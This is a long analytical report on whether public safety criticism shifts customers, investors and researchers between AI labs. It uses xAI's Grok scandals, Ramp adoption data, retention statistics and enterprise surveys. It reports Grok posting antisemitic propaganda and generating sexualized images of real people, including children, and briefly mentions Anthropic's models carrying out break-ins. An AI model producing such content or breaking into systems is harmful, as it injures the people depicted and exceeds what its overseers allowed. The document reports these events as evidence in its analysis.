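If the case for going easy on careful labs is right, a careless one should lose little in a scandal and should gain customers when critics turn on its more careful rivals. xAI is a good test of both. It got an F in the latest *AI Safety Index*, and its chatbot, Grok, has caused two of the industry's worst scandals. (After merging with SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, xAI became SpaceXAI and then SpaceXSI, but Ramp's tables still list it as xAI.)

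### Two scandals and the company's answers

In July 2025 xAI updated Grok to correct what Musk called a "center-left bias". Grok then posted antisemitic propaganda on X and called itself "MechaHitler", according to Gizmodo's *‘MechaHitler’ Is SpaceX’s Problem Now*. xAI apologized for the "horrific behavior" and blamed a code change that had been live for 16 hours, not the underlying model.

A day after the worst posts, xAI released a new model, Grok 4, without publishing any safety test results. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, called the company's handling of safety "completely irresponsible", and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release "reckless". Both worked for competitors, though Barak said competition wasn't his motive. In August xAI published a report on Grok 4's safety and a framework for managing extreme risks. It had already promised the framework for May, so the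 criticism may have sped up its release but wasn't the original reason for it.

The second scandal began around New Year 2026, when people used Grok to undress others in photographs, including children. Grok was producing thousands of sexualized images an hour, according to Social Media Today. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Britain's communications regulator, California's attorney general and the European Commission opened investigations. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok. xAI first restricted image generation on X to paying users, then said it would stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothes. Republic World's *Musk’s Grok Chatbot Falls Behind as ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini Surge Ahead* attributed the limits to the bans and restrictions abroad.

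The investigations were still going on when SpaceX prepared to sell shares that spring. SpaceX warned in its filing that they might lead to it losing access to some markets, The Jerusalem Post reported. It also listed reputational harm from Grok's "Spicy Mode", which produces sexual content, as a risk, according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026). SpaceX had set aside $530 million for litigation, some of it over Grok's images, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*.

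Deutscher (2026) reports in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* that Grok 4.7 came out in September 2026 with safety upgrades. The Future of Life Institute hasn't graded xAI since.

### Downloads peaked during the image scandal

Grok's monthly downloads peaked in January 2026, when the analytics firm AppMagic counted more than 20 million. IBTimes UK's *'OpenAI Is Coke, Grok Is RC Cola'* (2026) linked the peak to the update that let users undress people in photos. By April, downloads had fallen nearly 60%, to 8.3 million.

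Some people evidently came to Grok for the feature that caused the scandal, and xAI then restricted it, so the fall is not evidence of a public reaction against xAI. xAI probably did lose users because of the criticism, but only after governments had acted on it, and many of those users might never have come without the scandal.

The share of American AI users paying for Grok hardly changed, at 0.174% in the second quarter of 2026 compared with 0.173% a year earlier, according to a Recon Analytics survey of more than 260,000 users. Worldwide, 117 million people used Grok each month and 1.9 million, or 1.6%, paid for it, according to Fortune (2026). About 5% of ChatGPT's users paid in 2025. With so few subscribers, xAI had little to lose from a cancellation campaign.

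Grok did not benefit from the ChatGPT boycott either. Blacker reported that Grok's daily users in the US fell 28.2% between April and early summer, and found that casual users were the ones leaving. A growing share of those who stayed also used Claude or ChatGPT.

In August, just after Anthropic disclosed its models' break-ins, Claude's daily users in America fell 7% while Grok's increased. This looks more like the pattern that defenders of careful labs fear. But Apptopia credited Grok's gain to the release of Grok 4.6 on August 12, and Claude's daily users had already peaked in June.

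Advertisers have been less forgiving of Musk's companies than chatbot users have been. Engadget's *The SpaceX IPO plans are now public* reported that X's advertising revenue fell by $595 million in 2024 because of a "loss of advertising partners". The decline came before either Grok scandal and had more to do with X itself. Still, advertisers are publicly associated with X because their names appear next to whatever it publishes, while a company can use Grok to write code without telling anyone.

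### Government contracts

The clearest business setback from the July 2025 scandal was a delayed federal deal. Wired reported that the General Services Administration, which negotiates software deals for federal agencies, had dropped xAI from a planned announcement after the antisemitic posts. The agency signed a deal with xAI in late September, weeks after its deals with OpenAI and Anthropic. Agencies pay 42 cents each for Grok under the deal, so xAI lost almost no revenue from the delay, but it lost time to win over federal employees.

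The Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million within a week of the posts. In January 2026, at the height of the image scandal, Secretary Pete Hegseth said Grok would join the military's unclassified AI service. In May, xAI became one of seven companies on the department's classified networks, three months after Hegseth had moved to expel Anthropic. xAI may therefore have gained from the action against a careful rival, but that action came from the government rather than safety critics.

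Few civilian agencies use Grok. Reuters' *Exclusive-Grok falls flat in Washington, undercutting SpaceX's AI growth story* (2026) found Grok or xAI in three of more than 400 federal uses of AI that named a supplier. OpenAI's models, including those in Microsoft Copilot, accounted for 234, Google's for 33 and Anthropic's for 26. The records cover 2025, and most agencies could get Grok only in the last three months of that year, so a low count was to be expected.

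The reasons people gave Reuters mostly concern quality. A Pentagon source said colleagues preferred other tools in part because Grok is "just not the best model out there". xAI also lost a bid to build a product for the Department of Veterans Affairs, reportedly because Grok had not met the department's requirements, which may or may not have concerned safety. Vineet Jain, who runs the software company Egnyte, thought the low usage suggested that Grok lacked the security rigor agencies need, but no agency gave that as a reason.

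### Did October's new customers leave Anthropic or OpenAI?

Ramp's adoption rate for xAI has risen at every reading:

| | Adoption rate (%) | Around that time |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 0.6 | |
| July 2025 | 1.5 | Antisemitic posts; Grok 4 |
| Early January 2026 | about 2 | Image scandal |
| Mid-June 2026 | 3 | SpaceX lists its shares |
| August 2026 | 3.5 | SpaceX completes its purchase of Cursor |
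| September 2026 | 4.1 | Grok 4.7 |
| October 2026 | 6.3 | |

Kharazian ranked xAI among Ramp's fastest-growing suppliers in July 2025, the month Grok praised Hitler. xAI's new model is the obvious explanation for that growth. Ramp's (2026) reading from early January came too soon to show any effect of the image scandal. A month later, Kharazian (2026) placed xAI ninth among suppliers for new customers added, one place above OpenAI. A dip of a month or two could have fallen between readings, and Ramp's change of method in June may have raised the later ones. But there is no sign that either scandal drove businesses away in large numbers.

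Netskope, a security firm that monitors its corporate customers' web traffic, however, told Reuters that the share of employees using Grok had fallen from a peak of five in a thousand to two. This is compatible with Ramp's data, since more firms can pay for Grok while fewer employees open the free version at work. Netskope's customers may also be more cautious than Ramp's.

The October jump of 2.2 points was the largest of any developer that month. Kharazian attributes it to xAI's strong coding product, its popular new agent, Grok Bot, and its immense advantage in computing power, and he expects further gains for the same reasons. He compares xAI's path with Anthropic's, which also began with programmers. He doesn't mention safety, either as a reason to avoid xAI or to leave its rivals.

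A fourth possibility is that Ramp counted some customers who had only bought Cursor, a coding tool. Cursor became part of xAI on August 14 (SpaceXSI, 2026) and brought roughly 50,000 corporate clients, according to Forrester's *Will Enterprises Ever Choose SpaceX’s Grok And Cursor?* Kharazian doesn't say whether a firm that pays for Cursor counts as an xAI customer. If it does, much of the increase could come from Cursor customers whose bills now carry a different name, even if none of them chose Grok.

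If the new customers are real, more than half of xAI's gain probably came from firms that already had another supplier, because the share of firms that pay for AI but not for xAI fell from 51.8% in September to 50.5% in October. Those firms may have switched to Grok or added it.

Anthropic's adoption rate rose about a point in October and OpenAI's held flat, which suggests that most of xAI's new customers added it without dropping a rival. That isn't conclusive, because new customers can offset departures. If OpenAI still loses about 4% of its business customers each month, as Ramp estimated early in the year, then about 1.6% of all firms in the sample left it in October and as many joined. All of those departing firms could have gone to xAI without changing OpenAI's rate. But if xAI had suddenly begun taking customers from Anthropic and OpenAI, their combined growth should have slowed. Together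 they gained about as much in October as in September, while xAI's monthly gain nearly quadrupled.

The new customers also don't seem to have moved much work to Grok. In Ramp's narrower data on tokens, xAI's share of spending slipped from 2.5% in late September to 2.2% in late October. Total spending rose 8.9%, so xAI took in slightly less from these firms than before. Those figures may miss Grok Bot, which xAI sells by subscription, starting at $120 a month according to Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok Bot work assistant*. A gain of 2.2 points is about 1,900 of Ramp's businesses, and if each bought one subscription at that price, they would spend about $225,000 a month in total. A company of 22 people would spend as much if it matched the October median for the heaviest 1% of users, about $10,200 per employee.

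Jacob Coxon's warning would have been an odd reason to leave Anthropic for xAI, which had an F grade. The other developers with an F also gained almost nothing. In September, DeepSeek had 0.3% of businesses as customers and Mistral had 0.2%.

Large firms' doubts about xAI are partly about trust. Forrester questions whether a company whose founder would rather colonize Mars will look after corporate software for a decade, which is a concern about trust but not safety. Some well-known firms have overcome such doubts. In October, nine months after the image scandal, the management consultancy Bain let xAI name it as a launch partner in SpaceXSI's *Introducing the SpaceX Super Intelligence Partner Network* (2026).

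### The founders who left

xAI lost nearly all the people who started it. Most of its co-founders left between February and late March 2026, according to a letter described in Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). Banks (2026) writes that by March it had lost all of them, which must mean all except Musk. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has lost its founders on that scale.

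None of the best-known people who left xAI publicly blamed the scandals. Igor Babuschkin left in August 2025, a month after the antisemitic posts, to start an investment firm that would back AI safety research, but he praised Musk and the company as he left. Greg Yang stepped back in January 2026 because of Lyme disease. Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba left within about a day of each other in February, thanking their colleagues. Musk said he had reorganized the company, which had meant parting with some people. In March he wrote that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up", which suggests he was dissatisfied with its products.

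Founders may keep quiet about conduct they disliked at a former employer to protect their shares or their friends, so these statements are weak evidence of why they left. Former employees told The Verge in February that safety was a dead department at xAI and that Musk wanted Grok to be more unhinged. Some people could have left for those reasons, but they could also have left because of the merger, which gave the founders shares in a company about to go public.

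CNN reported that three people who worked on Grok's safety and behavior left in the weeks before the image scandal and gave no public reasons. The scandal can't have caused their departures, though their absence may have made it worse.

### Why SpaceX's valuation reveals little about xAI

In early January 2026, as the image scandal was spreading, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion, against a target of $15 billion. Press reports put its valuation at about $230 billion. Investors had presumably agreed to most of this before the images became news, so the round is a better test of the July scandal over Grok's antisemitic posts. Musk had valued xAI and X together at $113 billion when xAI bought X in March 2025, so the valuation about doubled despite the posts. Enthusiasm for AI was raising valuations everywhere, however, and xAI's might have risen more without them.

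SpaceX bought xAI on February 2 in a deal that valued it at $250 billion, about 9% more than in January. The higher valuation doesn't show that the image scandal did no damage, because Musk controlled both companies and there was no outside buyer to ask for a discount. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the merger as a transaction "between entities under common control".

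SpaceX then went public on June 12 and raised $75 billion. The total reached $86.2 billion after the banks sold extra shares, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic expects to match SpaceX’s record IPO size or top it*. A group of nonprofits had warned investors in May that xAI's poor safety record could become a liability for them.

The buyers were paying for rockets, satellite internet and a social network as well as Grok. At the $1.75 trillion valuation SpaceX was seeking, xAI's $250 billion would be about a seventh of the total. If the scandals had cut xAI's value by a tenth, SpaceX would have been worth 1.4% less, and any good news about a rocket could have hidden that drop.

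xAI's sales are hard to isolate because SpaceX reports them together with X's advertising and subscriptions. The combined unit brought in $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026). It had an operating loss of more than $6.3 billion in 2025. An independent company might have struggled to raise money with those results and two scandals. xAI didn't have to raise money on its own, because its owner also had a profitable satellite business and was willing to combine the two.

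SOC Investment Group, which advises union pension funds, complained to regulators that SpaceX had left the departures of xAI's founders out of its filing. It argued that the departures might have reduced the value of what SpaceX had bought. The complaint was about lost talent, and the group owned no SpaceX shares to sell.

### Anthropic's $15 billion a year

Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest AI customer. Under a deal signed in May 2026, it rents the Colossus 1 data center near Memphis for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Musk had recently called Anthropic "misanthropic and evil". According to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing*, the $15 billion a year nearly matches what SpaceX earned from rockets and satellite internet together in 2025.

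Grok earns far less than Anthropic pays in rent. If all 1.9 million Grok subscribers paid $120 a month, and surely most don't, they would bring in $228 million a month, less than a fifth of the rent. Two weeks of Anthropic's rent would more than cover the $530 million that SpaceX set aside for lawsuits.

This makes it hard to treat the two companies as simple rivals. Banks points out that SpaceX now gets paid whichever lab wins. A customer who switches from Claude to Grok brings SpaceX a little revenue. But if enough customers switched, Anthropic would need less computing power, and either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice. Criticism severe enough to shrink Anthropic could cost Grok's owner more than it gained from new subscribers.

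Anthropic needed the capacity, but renting it means that some of what customers pay for Claude now goes to the owner of xAI, one of the lowest-graded developers. The rent would come to about $45 billion over three years, more than twice what xAI raised from investors in January.

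## Which labs keep their staff, and where leavers go

Most staff figures cover a year or more, so analysts can't match them to a single scandal as they can with app downloads. The figures do show which labs people left and joined, and leavers' own accounts give some idea of why.

### Who stays for two years

The most quoted retention figures come from the *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025) by SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers through public LinkedIn profiles. SignalFire counted how many of each company's recruits were still there at the end of their second year. These recruits joined between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports newer figures from the British company Zeki Data, which compares arrivals with departures.

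| | Two-year retention rate | Arrivals per departure | Period of the arrivals figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 | 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 | Third quarter of 2026 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 | 2025 |
| Meta | 64% | 3 | 2025 |

DeepMind ranks second on one measure and last on the other, partly because of timing. Its arrivals-to-departures ratio was about 12 in the second quarter of 2023, when most of the people SignalFire followed were still in their first two years. Meta's retention rate covers the whole company, including Facebook and Instagram staff, because LinkedIn doesn't list Meta's AI division separately.

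Anthropic's 80% retention rate is based on few people. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reports that it had only 85 employees at the start of 2023, so SignalFire probably followed about a hundred. In a group that size, the gap between Anthropic and DeepMind is two people. The gap with OpenAI is 13, which is harder to attribute to chance.

Those people reached their second anniversaries by early 2025, before most of the criticism of Anthropic, so the 80% figure can't measure how Anthropic's staff reacted to it. The board crisis and the safety resignations may have affected OpenAI's 67%, but some of its recruits had completed their two years before either event.

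SignalFire's *State of Talent Report*, published in June 2026, doesn't update these rates. It combines data from six labs and mainly describes the jobs people do there.

### How size and growth affect the ratios

SignalFire's 2025 report put engineers' moves from OpenAI to Anthropic at eight for every one the other way, and moves from DeepMind to Anthropic at nearly 11 to one. SignalFire doesn't specify whether it compared numbers of people or rates. If it compared numbers, the sizes of the labs matter a lot. In late 2023 OpenAI had 770 employees and Anthropic had 300. If a tenth of each had moved to the other, 77 people would have joined Anthropic and 30 would have joined OpenAI, a ratio of 2.6 to 1 despite equal rates of switching. With labs of those sizes, an eightfold difference in numbers would mean that OpenAI's engineers were about three times as likely to switch as Anthropic's.

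SignalFire expected some imbalance because Anthropic was "the hot new startup" and DeepMind had a larger, longer-serving team. Long-serving employees have usually earned most of the shares they were promised, while recent recruits would forfeit theirs by leaving. Noncompete agreements may also keep some people at DeepMind who would rather leave. Fortune (2025) mentioned strict noncompetes among the labs' methods of keeping researchers, and British courts sometimes enforce them, while California's generally don't.

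Zeki's data avoid one of these problems, because they cover only research and advanced engineering jobs, about 20,900 people at ten companies. A new salesperson therefore can't offset a departing researcher. But fast growth still raises the ratio. Zeki found that since 2022 such staff had grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic and 97% at OpenAI. The ratios imply roughly these flows over a year for every 1,000 people each lab started with:

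| | Net growth | Arrivals | Departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,520 | 1,592 | 72 |
| OpenAI | 970 | 1,176 | 206 |

If OpenAI had grown as fast as Anthropic and still lost 206 people, its ratio would have been 8.4 instead of 5.7. That is still far below Anthropic's 22, so Anthropic leads mostly because fewer people left.

Anthropic's employees may have stayed for the money. In a share sale early in 2026, investors were ready to buy up to $6 billion of stock from employees, but the employees wouldn't sell that much, SightsIn Plus reported. The sale valued the company at $350 billion, and by May investors valued it at $965 billion. Employees with shares still to earn had a strong financial reason to stay, whatever they thought of the company's safety policy.

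Anthropic also had little trouble filling jobs. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimated in November 2026 that its median employee had worked there for roughly nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus*. If he is right, about half the staff joined since February, when Anthropic gave up its general promise to pause. But these hires include salespeople and accountants, so the estimate doesn't show whether safety researchers were equally willing to join.

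### Where DeepMind's leavers went

Of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. The other 40% went elsewhere, some to start companies. So at least 39% joined a lab with a better safety grade than DeepMind's, and at least 21% joined one with a worse grade. Some of the rest may also have joined labs with worse grades, since Zeki found that Mistral, which has an F, was among the main companies that gained as DeepMind's share of hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell.

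Safety doesn't seem to have been the reason people left DeepMind. Three current and two former employees told Nolan about cash-heavy offers from Meta and Microsoft, frustration over Google's place in the AI race, low morale and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public. Zeki's researchers thought stricter rules on publishing research had also made DeepMind less attractive. One former engineer complained that people who had joined a research lab were suddenly asked to build products for Google.

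These moves are a useful baseline. Anthropic was the most popular destination among people who mostly weren't motivated by safety, so many staff moving to Anthropic isn't in itself evidence that they cared about it. The baseline also suggests that about a fifth of a lab's departing researchers might go to Meta even if nobody had criticized the lab. The claim about careless rivals would be supported only if criticism increased either the number of people leaving or the share of them who choose a less careful developer.

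Anthropic was the top destination during a year that included Mikhail Samin's accusations, the policy revision and Mrinank Sharma's resignation. The year ended just before Jacob Coxon resigned, so these figures don't measure how researchers reacted to his resignation.

### Meta's offers in 2025

Meta's recruiting drive in the summer of 2025 is the clearest case of researchers moving from careful labs to a less careful one. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, set up a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs and promised "personal superintelligence for everyone" in a memo (Fortune, 2025). Jackson (2025), in *Meta's New Superintelligence Division*, counted 11 researchers hired from other companies: seven from OpenAI, two from DeepMind, one from Anthropic and one from the hardware company Sesame.

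Sam Altman said Meta was offering as much as $100 million in signing bonuses or first-year pay, though some researchers connected to Meta called such figures "fake news", according to Quartz. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, told staff it felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something". OpenAI was "recalibrating comp" in response, according to The Decoder's *After Meta's recruiting push, OpenAI tries to retain talent*. Altman predicted in a memo that "missionaries will beat mercenaries", but Gizmodo noted that he also used it to promise a pay review for the whole research organization. Chen later said that Meta had pursued half of his direct reports, according to Fortune (2025).

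Keenable's *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025* (2026) lists 41 publicly reported moves among seven labs from January 2025 to late August 2026. Of these, 24 were to Meta, including 13 in June 2025. The list is probably skewed toward Meta, because journalists covered its hiring closely and rarely report when ordinary engineers change jobs.

Money explains these moves much better than safety criticism. They came in a burst when Meta made its offers, a year after OpenAI's safety resignations, and no recruit appears to have cited OpenAI's handling of risk. Researchers who left OpenAI over safety are unlikely to have chosen Meta, which had a worse safety grade.

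Criticism might still have weakened people's loyalty to OpenAI, making them easier to hire away with higher pay. Anthropic's experience seems to support this, because only one of Meta's first 11 hires came from Anthropic, even though Dario Amodei refused to match Meta's offers. He said matching them would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta hadn't approached, according to OODA Loop. If a reputation for care helps Anthropic keep people without matching such offers, damage to that reputation could raise its wage bill before anyone left.

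But eight people are too few to show a difference in loyalty. If Meta had picked eight employees at random from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the two companies' relative sizes were the same as in late 2023, seven or more would have come from OpenAI about 30% of the time.

Several of Meta's prized recruits left quickly, some for OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). The article also reported that Amodei was worried about people joining Anthropic for the money rather than the mission.

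Pay also drew people back to OpenAI after years of safety criticism. In January 2026 three founding members of Thinking Machines Lab, which former OpenAI staff had started, returned to OpenAI. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, that the departures "have more to do with money than otherwise". Kahn and Goldman also pointed to the big labs' greater computing power. They noted that Chinese labs don't compete for the same people, so Meta and xAI are the less careful labs that most researchers in America could realistically join.

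### Safety researchers left faster

Safety staff at OpenAI left at a much higher rate than their colleagues in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo told Goldman (2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*) that about 14 of the roughly 30 people working on long-term dangers had left by late August. If they had left at the rate SignalFire found for OpenAI's recruits as a whole, about four would have gone in those eight months.

Kokotajlo is a critic of OpenAI and his numbers are approximate, but an error of two or three people wouldn't change the conclusion. He described the departures as uncoordinated, with "people sort of individually giving up". He suspected those who left shared his view that OpenAI wasn't ready for the systems it was building, though he couldn't speak for all of them. OpenAI had also dissolved the Superalignment team in May, which would have unsettled its members whatever they thought about risk.

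Many of the alignment researchers who left OpenAI went to Anthropic. Jan Leike wrote that he was joining "to continue the superalignment mission", and Fortune (2024) thought his new job sounded almost identical to his old one. Brandom (2026), in *The AI lab revolving door spins ever faster*, reported that researchers were still making the move, with the senior safety researcher Andrea Vallone the latest example. These people kept doing similar work at the lab with the best safety grade.

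Some people also moved to OpenAI. In February 2026 it filled a senior safety job with someone from Anthropic (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Fills Safety Job Listed at $555,000 With Anthropic Hire*, 2026). Lilian Weng, who had led safety research at OpenAI before helping to found Thinking Machines, returned to OpenAI that summer. She reportedly went to work on AI that improves later AI, a technology that worries many safety researchers. She said that being a co-founder had harmed her health and that she wanted a more focused role.

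Others left AI development, but nobody appears to have published a count of how many went to nonprofits or government. New York Magazine interviewed eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind in October 2026. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司* (不懂经, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the interviews, describes former staff turning to public advocacy or independent auditing, including at a new organization called AVERI. David Robinson, who left OpenAI's safety team that autumn, argued in The Atlantic for safeguards like those at nuclear plants, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).

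### What leavers say about their reasons

Of the eight people New York Magazine interviewed, some left because they feared losing control of the technology, some because they objected to military work, and some because they thought they could study unemployment and social change better from outside. They knew about the risks when they joined, and some joined because of them. 不懂经 thinks they later lost trust in the companies and the people running them. That fits leaving because of what they saw at work better than leaving because of outside critics.

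Leavers have reasons to hide their motives. According to the commentary, companies have tied departing employees' shares to a promise not to disparage their former employer. OpenAI and Anthropic dropped such terms in 2024, but people who still own shares lose money if they hurt the company. These pressures would make safety seem a less important reason for leaving than it was. But someone who moved for $10 million may prefer to talk about the mission, which would make safety seem more important. Coxon's explanation is more credible than most because he gave up shares by leaving Anthropic when he did.

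Coxon is also the clearest example of a researcher attracted by a lab's reputation for safety. He moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in May 2026 because of that reputation, according to The State of AI. Safety advocates had accused Anthropic of breaking its promise to pause three months earlier, but the company evidently still appealed to him. He quit four months after joining. Because he had come for Anthropic's safety reputation, he may have been harder to keep once he concluded that good intentions weren't enough.

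Many worried employees protest without leaving. By late July 2026, 1,134 people had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement by AI company employees, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 62 from Meta. Amodei and the chief scientists of several labs also signed, so signing did not always mean opposing management. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, Curi (2026) quoted an unnamed OpenAI investor who thought AI companies had to put safety first and accept regulation to keep their best researchers. If that investor is right, public criticism could help a lab hire in the long run, provided the lab responds to it.

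### What applicants want

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine-learning researchers, found that 68% wanted AI safety, broadly defined, to get more priority. Researchers who want this for the field may still take the best-paid job themselves. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, asked 254 recent AI PhD graduates about their career preferences, and 80% planned to enter academia or industry in the United States. No published survey seems to cover whether a lab's safety record affected which job researchers took.

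The share of job offers that candidates accept would be a more direct measure than a survey. SignalFire's *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025) put Anthropic's acceptance rate at 88% for technical jobs and 95% for sales and marketing jobs. Those figures date from July 2025, before the sharpest criticism, and there is no later figure to compare them with. They also exclude anyone whom criticism had deterred from applying.

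Critics have tried to discourage people from applying to AI labs. One target was 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that is one of the main career advisers for people worried about AI. In *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, Remmelt objected that it was sending readers unprepared to lab job listings. 80,000 Hours replied that working at a lab, even outside safety, could be the best step for some readers, and it continued to list the jobs.

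### Who gained from safety departures

The 2024 departures from OpenAI are the most likely case in which safety concerns moved a noticeable number of people to another lab. About ten more people left than expected from the company's usual departure rate, though some of them might have left even if nobody had criticized the company publicly. Those whose destinations are known went to Anthropic, new companies and organizations outside AI development.

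No prominent person who left OpenAI or Anthropic over safety is known to have joined Meta, xAI or a Chinese developer. Prominent leavers are a biased sample, and less well-known engineers could have left OpenAI over safety and joined Meta. Still, if the prominent leavers had followed the same pattern as departures from DeepMind, about a fifth of them should have joined Meta.

The larger harm may have been to OpenAI's own behavior. According to Curi, researchers and other employees said they had helped move the company from resisting regulation toward working with lawmakers, and it backed an independent auditing bill in California at the last minute. Its president, Greg Brockman, also dropped plans to give another $25 million to a political group that some researchers had criticized. Each safety-minded person who leaves for Anthropic reduces that pressure, so OpenAI may become less careful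 even if no careless rival hires the people who leave.

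## Why business customers change AI supplier, and where they go

Unlike an engineer, who has to leave OpenAI to join Anthropic, a company can buy from both. A business that becomes less keen on one lab often keeps its account there and gives its next project to another, so it is hard to tell when a lab has lost a customer or which lab has gained one. Surveys show roughly why companies change suppliers and loosely narrow down where their business goes.

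### What buyers mean by safety

In Menlo Ventures' 2024 survey, 46% of buyers gave "security and safety considerations" as a reason for changing models, 44% named price, 42% performance and 41% expanded capabilities. With 600 respondents, sampling error alone is about four points either way, so the four reasons are practically tied. The percentages add up to 173%, so many buyers gave more than one reason.

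Menlo didn't define safety, but other answers in its survey suggest that buyers had data privacy and accuracy in mind. Companies blamed data privacy for 21% of their failed AI projects, and blamed hallucinations (false statements that models make with confidence) for 15%. Earlier that year, buyers surveyed by a16z said they wanted "control", which meant keeping their data secure and understanding why a model gives a certain answer. Buyers could want all of this without having thought about whether AI might escape human control.

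A newer survey with clearer wording points the same way. For Morning Consult's *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026), the polling company questioned 3,003 American managers in July 2026. Among large companies that had changed their AI tools in the past year, these percentages gave each item as a major reason:

| | 5,000 or more employees | 1,000 to 4,999 employees |
|---|---|---|
| Better quality or performance | 49 | 65 |
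| Security, privacy or data governance | 48 | 65 |
| Lower total cost | 22 | 28 |

The security answer is about what happens to a company's data. A bank would choose it if its lawyers disliked where a supplier stored customer records. A manager who had lost faith in OpenAI after Jan Leike's resignation would have to interpret its wording very loosely to choose it.

Criticism could still influence these buyers through their legal departments. At the largest companies, 73% of managers called legal, risk and compliance requirements very important in choosing an AI platform. Unlike an open letter, a lawsuit or a government label turns a complaint about a lab into a compliance problem, as happened when an Anthropic partner serving the FDA switched models.

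In Morning Consult's *Enterprise AI for SMBs* (2026), the top consideration for managers at small and midsize firms was "trustworthy AI", followed by predictable costs. "Trustworthy" could mean accurate, private or made by decent people. The obstacles the managers named were more mundane: 27.9% cited complicated pricing, 24.1% doubts about compatibility with their old systems, and 22.4% bad contract terms.

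Performance is the other common reason given for changing supplier. Menlo Ventures (2025) concluded from its mid-2025 survey that companies change models for performance, not price. But only about 17 of the 150 respondents had changed supplier in the past year, and 23% hadn't changed models at all. The survey is therefore poor evidence of why companies leave a lab, though it is decent evidence that they like new models.

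The motives buyers report also depend heavily on the question. In the 2024 survey where 44% cited price as a reason to change models, only 1% mentioned it as a concern in choosing AI applications. Models and applications are different purchases, but probably not different enough to explain that gap. Buyers may also cite security to pollsters because it sounds more respectable than price.

### Would a company pay more for a safer lab?

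No published experiment seems to have tested how much business customers value a supplier's safety grade. Researchers could run a simple one by showing purchasing managers pairs of offers that differ in price, quality and the supplier's safety grade, and asking which they would buy. If raising the grade from C to B attracted as many extra buyers as a 5% price cut, managers would value the better grade at 5% of the price.

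The closest experiment, *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025), studied 829 ordinary people in the United States, Australia, China and Germany. Each imagined a medical, financial or educational situation and chose between pairs of AI systems with different traits. None of them was spending an employer's money, and they were comparing systems rather than the companies that make them.

In a much larger experiment, reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 14,239 people each judged 18 proposals for regulating AI. Making safety the goal raised a proposal's chance of being picked by 12.5 percentage points on average, though the effect was about one point in one country and 22 in another. This shows that many people want safer AI, but not that they would pay a supplier for it. Someone might want a law because they expect companies, including their own, to buy whatever works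 best for the money.

### Most companies pay several labs

Wang and colleagues surveyed 100 very large companies for a16z and found that 78% used OpenAI's models in production and 44% used Anthropic's, so at least 22% used both. The overlap is probably much higher, since 81% were using or testing three or more model families, up from 68% less than a year earlier. In YipitData's panel of about 1,000 midsize and large companies, about 85% used OpenAI and 55% used Anthropic, so at least about 40% used both.

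Companies add AI suppliers far more often than they drop them. Morning Consult found that 44% of the largest companies had added an AI platform over the past year, while 5% had cut the number they used. (Neither figure counts companies that swapped one platform for another.) But 36% thought they might replace a main platform within the next year.

In its February 2026 analysis, Ramp found that 16% of all businesses in its sample paid both OpenAI and Anthropic, or about four in five of Anthropic's customers. Ramp put the share at 8% a year earlier, but that can't also be a share of all businesses, because Ramp reported that only 4% paid Anthropic at all at that time.

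Businesses could have been switching from OpenAI to Anthropic even though both labs lost about 4% of their customers a month. Ramp concluded from those similar rates that they weren't switching, but 4% of OpenAI's customers is about 1.5% of all businesses in the sample. If all the businesses that left OpenAI in January had gone to Anthropic, they would have made up about 40% of Anthropic's new customers that month, with no rise in OpenAI's cancellation rate.

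The overlap in customers gives a better limit on how many businesses left OpenAI for Anthropic. In January 2026, after two years of public complaints about OpenAI, 21% of Anthropic's customers, or about 4% of all businesses, didn't pay OpenAI. That group includes every business that had switched from OpenAI and stayed with Anthropic, but also firms that had never been OpenAI customers, so at most about a fifth of Anthropic's customers had switched.

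Businesses can buy from several AI labs at once, so one lab can gain revenue without another losing any. If a company that spends $100,000 a year on OpenAI's models adds $50,000 a year of Anthropic's, OpenAI's share of the company's spending falls from 100% to 67%, but OpenAI still receives $100,000 a year.

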